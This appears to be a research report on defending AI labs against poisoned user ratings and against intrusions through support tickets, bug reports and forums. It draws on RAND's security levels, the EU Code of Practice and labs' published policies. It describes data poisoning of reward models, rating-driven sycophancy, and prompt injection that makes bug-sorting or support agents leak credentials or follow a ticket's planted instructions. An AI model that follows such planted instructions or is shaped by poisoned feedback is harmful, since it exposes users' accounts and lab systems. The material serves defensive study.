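Filters look for bad ratings among those that remain after the cap. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that they work best when they consider a user's whole record. The Meta researchers used labels from simulated users to train a small program to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Without a filter, the program's error rate was 31%, compared with 4% when all the users were honest. Removing individual labels that looked wrong reduced it to 19%. Removing the most suspicious users as well reduced it to 12%, and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when there were no trolls.

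The filter failed against trolls who sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all as safe. The error rate rose from 21% without a filter to 28% with the best user-based one. The filter probably failed because it judged each label using models trained on the same polluted data. A lab can reduce this problem by checking users' ratings against a smaller set from people it trusts. The experiment was also unusually severe because half of the users were trolls, a higher share than any lab expects.

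Meta applied the idea to data from a public chatbot designed to keep learning from its users. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that methods based on users' records were again better at detecting bad contributions. Reviewers judged 31% of a sample of people's messages to the chatbot to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate, so misuse was common even without an organised campaign.

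Capping the number of ratings used from each user can make it harder to filter out untrustworthy users, because five ratings provide little evidence about a user. The lab can avoid this by using all of a user's ratings to decide whether to trust them before choosing the few it will train on.

Filters also have trouble catching votes that look normal. Baumgärtner and colleagues found detection ineffective against their poisoned data because the hostile answers closely resembled honest ones. Keeping the reward model's training data separate from the chatbot's did help, since the same hostile examples could not then influence both.

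If a lab waits a month before training on a rating, its other defences have time to work. It can drop votes from accounts it has since banned for spam or fraud, and it can recognise a campaign that was invisible in its first few days. The delay matters little when new models appear every few months, but it would be a major drawback for Cursor, whose method works best with feedback on the version it is currently training.

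Held-out tests use questions that the lab keeps out of training. Bursztein recommends a fixed set that every new version must pass, and comparing the old and new versions on the same traffic. The fixed set catches only the faults someone thought of, and OpenAI had not included sycophancy in its tests. The comparison can reveal a change that nobody predicted, but only if the questions cover the affected subject. Ten thousand general questions may not include any about a particular company's finances. The lab could therefore draw some test questions from the feedback. If 200 ratings concern the same obscure subject, it can ask both versions about that subject and have a person review any difference.

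Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use. OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o about three days after the update's rollout ended, which is fast for a product of that size. But the update's sycophancy was easy to notice because it affected conversations on every subject. A model that writes insecure code for one type of task could remain in use for months before anyone connected the failures. After a rollback, the lab also has to find and remove the ratings responsible, or the next training run may bring the fault back. It can find them only if it has recorded which ratings went into each version.

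Limiting how strongly ratings count towards the final score also helps. Meta's gentler version gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Other signals can then outweigh the ratings, but only on matters those signals measure. A reward model that penalises harmful content won't necessarily penalise a calm, well-written false statement about unemployment.

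### What labs have not published

Meta has been unusually open about how it filters user feedback. Han and colleagues call this feedback "occasionally adversarial", and they found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. They tried removing adversarial examples with a safety filter, but this helped only marginally, so they did no major filtering and relied on the separate safety score to correct for the examples they kept. That may work against users who reward dangerous answers, but it was not designed to stop a campaign that promotes a product or a false claim.

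OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that user ratings can enter training, but neither appears to have said how many it uses, how much weight they get, whether it limits ratings per account, how long it waits before using them, or how many it rejects.

Anthropic removes the link between rated conversations and users' identities. This protects users if someone steals the archive, but without some label for the account, the company could not later cap one person's contributions or remove them after an attack. It could apply the cap before it removes the link, or replace the identity with a random code that still groups one user's ratings together. Anthropic has not said whether it does either.

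Labs can justify keeping their exact limits secret, because an attacker who knows that the limit is five ratings will stop at five. A lab could still disclose that it has a per-account limit, that it tests new model versions for narrow changes, and how many coordinated campaigns it has found. Hillel and colleagues say they have contacted major providers about their findings, but none appears to have said publicly what it changed in response.

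## Separation and verification practices for labs that hold model weights

Published security standards for AI labs focus on model weights and contain little about support tickets, bug reports or user ratings. Many of their measures would still limit what an intruder could reach after getting in through one of these channels.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attack a system should withstand and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

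| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Least privilege, a second login factor, antivirus software |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort attacks by professional hackers | Email security tools, hardware security keys, supplier reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted access to the weights, approval by several people, background checks |
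| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights on isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights completely offline except in production use |

The levels depend on the effort behind an attack, not on the attacker's nationality. The group that sent malware to OpenAI staff as ChatGPT support requests in 2024 may have worked for a state, but its methods were unsophisticated, and email filtering is an SL2 measure. The same group could put far more effort into a later attempt. From SL3 upwards a lab also needs independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

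RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It listed most attack methods only after finding real cases of them, so the list rests largely on evidence. It chose the measures for each security level through repeated consultation rather than tests of how well each measure works, so those choices rest more on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

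RAND's summaries of the five levels include phishing drills, supplier reviews and bug bounties, but no measure specific to support desks or user ratings. RAND left out data poisoning and prompt injection that doesn't run code because it judged that attackers were less likely to use them to steal weights. Leaving out prompt injection looks less safe after the research on AI agents that sort public bug reports at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An agent that reads a file without running code can still leak a credential, and RAND itself says attackers can use stolen credentials to reach more valuable systems.

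In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to unreleased research and listed 44 methods of attacking it. RAND calls this framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision also appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that face the strongest attackers. RAND had concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

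### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Labs can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement of the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

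The Code requires each lab to define the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It doesn't name state hackers, so a lab has to plan for them only if it expects them. The Code's minimum is therefore probably closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4. It also lists specific measures, such as filtering email for suspicious attachments, encrypting unreleased weights, and checking at least every six months who has access to them. A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

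The Code covers inbound channels in more detail than RAND's summaries do, mostly in favour of opening them. It suggests monitoring released models through means such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, and it requires labs to give outsiders a secure way to report security problems. But apart from general measures such as email filtering and staff training, it contains little to protect the people and software that read these messages, so an engineer at a lab that follows the Code closely could still open a stranger's file on a work laptop.

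The Code requires labs to check training data for signs of tampering, which would include any user ratings they train on. However, it places this rule under insider threats and does not specify how to check or how much hostile data a check should be able to find.

### What the labs have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has instead separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

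Anthropic thinks that models able to automate AI research would probably need protection roughly in line with SL4, but this is a recommendation for the industry, not a promise. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects and keep complete logs of critical development work. AI would search these logs for threats and for training data that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for Claude, so it might catch some poisoned ratings.

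The policy mentions bug bounties as a way to find jailbreaks. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding them than its bounty participants, which would make it less dependent on outside submissions. The planned protections include none specifically for support desks. The industry recommendations include central control of outside applications and software updates. Three months later, a flaw in outside software let researchers into Anthropic's internal systems.

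OpenAI and Google DeepMind also link security to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for those with "Critical" capability. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refer to RAND's security levels, from SL2 for several kinds of misuse up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Both frameworks cover dangerous capabilities, so they leave the daily handling of tickets and ratings to other policies.

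### Limiting what an intruder can reach

A lab can start by using separate accounts for each public service. A help forum account then works only on the forum, and employees who moderate the forum use accounts unconnected to their work logins. RAND recommends single sign-on for corporate systems because each additional way of logging in gives attackers another target. Labs can follow this advice and still keep the forum separate, as long as single sign-on covers only staff systems.

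Unusually direct evidence supports the use of separate identities. OpenAI says that fixing its login in 2026 closed the route from the help forum to staff accounts while the forum software was still vulnerable.

Attachments need a different kind of separation. The lab can open each file in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with no staff login and no connection to internal systems. The machine makes a plain image or text copy for the reader, and the lab then deletes the machine. Any malware in the file would take over a computer with nothing on it. An engineer who needs the original can view it remotely on the machine's screen without downloading it.

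At SL3, RAND recommends enforcing such rules in software whenever possible instead of relying on staff to remember them. It gives the example of millions of emails meant for the US military's .mil addresses that people sent to Mali's .ml addresses. More training would hardly have prevented those typing errors, but software could have blocked the messages. None of the published cases at AI labs compares opening files in isolation with opening them normally, so the argument for isolation rests on expert judgement and on how malware works.

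Any machine that reads outside input, whether it runs an AI agent or an image decoder, should also hold no credentials and return only a limited result for a separate program to check. The evidence for this is strong, because leftover credentials undid earlier precautions in the bug-sorting agents at Anthropic and Google. The Code requires isolation around models to stop them from copying themselves out of the lab. The same isolation helps when a stranger's text has taken control of a model, but only if the isolated environment contains no useful credentials.

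Measures closer to the weights assume that an intruder has already taken over an employee's account. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. It suggests letting no more than 20 people make such copies. Someone who controls one account then can't copy the weights without other people's approval. The lab also has to remove any shortcuts, such as a command that forces a change through without approval.

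Two-person approval can fail if an intruder takes over two accounts. A lab can't rule this out, since the malware emails of 2024 went to several OpenAI employees. At SL4, RAND also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. An attacker who controls several employees' computers then can't approve a change and have it take effect overnight while everyone else is asleep. Nobody has published a case in which two-person approval stopped a theft of a lab's weights, so the recommendation to require it also rests on expert judgement.

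Because model weights are large, limiting how much data a server can send out makes them slow to steal. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send only 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, since a compressed or partial copy may still work well. Copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

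RAND also suggests a looser limit of one gigabyte per researcher per month, with at most 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could copy the full terabyte in 20 months, so the lab also needs a limit on the total. RAND gives the example of 1% of the weights per year, which for this model would be 10 gigabytes, less than a single researcher's yearly allowance. These numbers are illustrations, and a lab that adopted them without doing the calculations could end up with much weaker protection than it expected.

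Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. The limits do little to protect unreleased research, because the 400 kilobytes allowed out each hour can hold around 65,000 words of plain text, enough for many research memos.

### Four things to verify

Labs may need to check who sent a message, who owns an account, whether a report is true, and whether ratings come from independent people. Passing one of these checks is almost no evidence that the others would pass.

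A support form that requires a login ties each message to an account. An email address is much weaker evidence of who sent a message, because anyone can open a free email account under any name. When a message or call appears to come from a colleague, the recipient can check by calling that colleague on the number in the staff directory.

Checking who owns an account matters most when someone asks for a reset. At SL1, RAND accepts a password plus a code from a text message or app. Attackers can get around these codes, and RAND cites a criminal service that helped them do so for $400 a month. At SL2, RAND therefore requires hardware security keys for sensitive work. These keys respond only to the genuine website, so a user can't mistakenly give a key's code to a fake one.

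A hardware key offers little protection if support staff will replace it for anyone with a convincing story. In July 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Britain and Canada warned about a criminal group called Scattered Spider. Its members had phoned companies' help desks, posed as employees, and persuaded support staff to reset passwords and move the second login factor to a device the group controlled. The agencies recommend login factors that resist phishing, but a lab also has to make its reset process at least as secure as the login.

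The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, offer a way to verify people who ask to recover an account. The guidelines, revised in 2025, reject security questions such as the name of a first pet. Facts from stored support tickets have the same weakness, because a thief may know them. To recover an account, the owner can use codes saved earlier or sent to a registered address, get help from a contact named in advance, or go through a new identity check. The service must also notify the owner, who can object if someone else made the request.

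With a bug report, who sent it matters less than whether the lab can reproduce the bug on an isolated machine. Reproducing the bug shows that it exists, but not that the submitted files are safe or that the bug is as serious as the reporter believes. Engineers therefore shouldn't move the files to a more trusted computer just because the report turned out to be true.

To cap or filter ratings effectively, a lab needs to know whether 200 votes came from 200 people or from one person with 200 accounts. At SL3, RAND recommends looking for unusual activity across all users as well as for each user separately, to catch an attacker who uses many fictitious accounts to try to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of questions. The same analysis could find groups of accounts that rate the same obscure subject in the same way, though it might also flag thousands of real users who asked about that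 subject after watching a popular video.

### A ticket with an attachment

Suppose a business customer reports that a lab's coding tool freezes whenever it opens a certain project, and attaches the project and a log. An AI agent can't solve the problem and a contractor can't reproduce it, so an engineer who works on the tool has to look at the project. Suppose also that the project is malicious. The customer may be an impostor, or may not know that someone has tampered with it.

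In a connected design, everyone opens the same ticket in the same system. The AI agent can look up and change customers' accounts. The contractor can search all old tickets. The engineer downloads the project to a work laptop that is logged in to the code repository, staff chat and a coding agent. The engineer's account can also read the model weights. This arrangement can develop without anyone being careless, because each connection saves somebody time.

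In a separated design, a program removes login tokens from the log when the customer uploads it. The AI agent can read the text and draft a reply, but it has no access to accounts. The contractor sees a converted copy, and only while the case is open. The engineer starts a disposable machine with the coding tool and a test account, opens the original project there, and reproduces the freeze. After finding the cause, the engineer writes a small new file that triggers the same fault, then repairs the tool on the ordinary laptop, where the customer's project is never copied.

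The table shows what an intruder could reach after a compromise at each step. Its contents are inferred from how the two designs work, since no lab has published such a comparison.

| Where the compromise happens | Connected design | Separated design |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent follows instructions in the ticket | Customers' accounts and their data | This ticket, and a misleading draft reply |
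| The contractor's login falls into the wrong hands | The whole ticket archive, including live login tokens | Converted copies from the contractor's open cases |
| The file takes over the machine on which the engineer opens it | Source code, staff messages, the coding agent and possibly the weights | One disposable machine with a test account |
| An attacker takes over the engineer's work account in some other way | The same systems, including the weights | The code and messages the engineer needs, but no copy of the weights without other people's approval |
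| A thief copies the archive after the case closes | The project, the log and any tokens that still work | The text of the ticket |

The separated design still has weak points. The program that converts files could contain a flaw, which is why it also needs to run on a disposable machine. The software that shows the engineer the remote screen could have one too. An attacker could also use the ticket to persuade the engineer to do something harmful on the ordinary laptop, such as installing a supposedly missing component. Under either design, an attacker who takes over the engineer's work account would still see a lot of unreleased research. Two-person approval for the weights doesn't prevent that, so the lab also has to limit which projects each engineer can open.

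### Costs and objections

Separation makes some support slower. Suppose a lab receives 1,000 tickets a day, an engineer has to open an original file for 50 of them, and using the disposable machine adds three minutes each time. That takes two and a half hours of engineers' time a day, which is manageable for a large company. Customers with unusual faults are affected most, for instance when nobody can reproduce the fault on another computer. An engineer may then need a live session on the customer's machine, with the customer watching, which takes longer to arrange than sending a file.

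Restrictions on the weights have bigger drawbacks. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and fits none of its recommended interfaces. Strict limits could slow work that makes models safer. RAND proposes an isolated network in a controlled room, where researchers can run any code but can't take data out. It admits that this is expensive and hard to scale. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. A lab can at least begin by removing access from employees who never use it, since that doesn't slow research.

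Monitoring that covers everything researchers do will also record private remarks and half-formed criticism of the company. Employees who fear this may stop reporting problems in writing. A lab can reduce the harm by recording access to sensitive systems in detail, recording very little ordinary conversation, and requiring a reason before anyone reads an individual's records. Stricter identity checks reduce users' privacy because the lab has to collect more identity documents, so it should skip the checks for requests that don't need them, such as a question about why a program crashes.

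The Code recommends anonymous reporting channels, which are mostly compatible with verification if the lab verifies the report instead of the reporter. A customer's employee who notices a dangerous flaw but fears for their job can then warn the lab without giving a name. However, the lab can't rank anonymous reports by the sender's record and may have to let them wait longer. It also can't easily ask follow-up questions unless the channel lets the reporter return to the case with an access code.

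Under the Code, a lab may block independent evaluators from publishing their findings for no more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase a serious risk or a longer delay is exceptionally necessary for some other reason. The Code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow the rules. These protections apply to outside experts with access to a model for testing, and they don't clearly cover a member of the public who finds a flaw by accident. A lab could extend both protections to everyone who reports in good faith, with little risk to its security.

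Staff workarounds are the most serious practical objection to strict controls, because a strict rule that people evade can be worse than a milder one they follow. RAND cites a survey in which 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62% shared them by text message or email. Limits on the official server also do not cover extra copies of weights kept elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but gives no figures and names no lab.

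RAND's SL2 includes making it very easy for employees to report a lost device without blame, so that the security team finds out quickly. A lab can treat workarounds to security rules the same way, by asking which rule was the obstacle and what the employee was trying to do. If engineers keep emailing customers' files to themselves because the disposable machine takes five minutes to start, the lab should make it start faster, and then block the emails.
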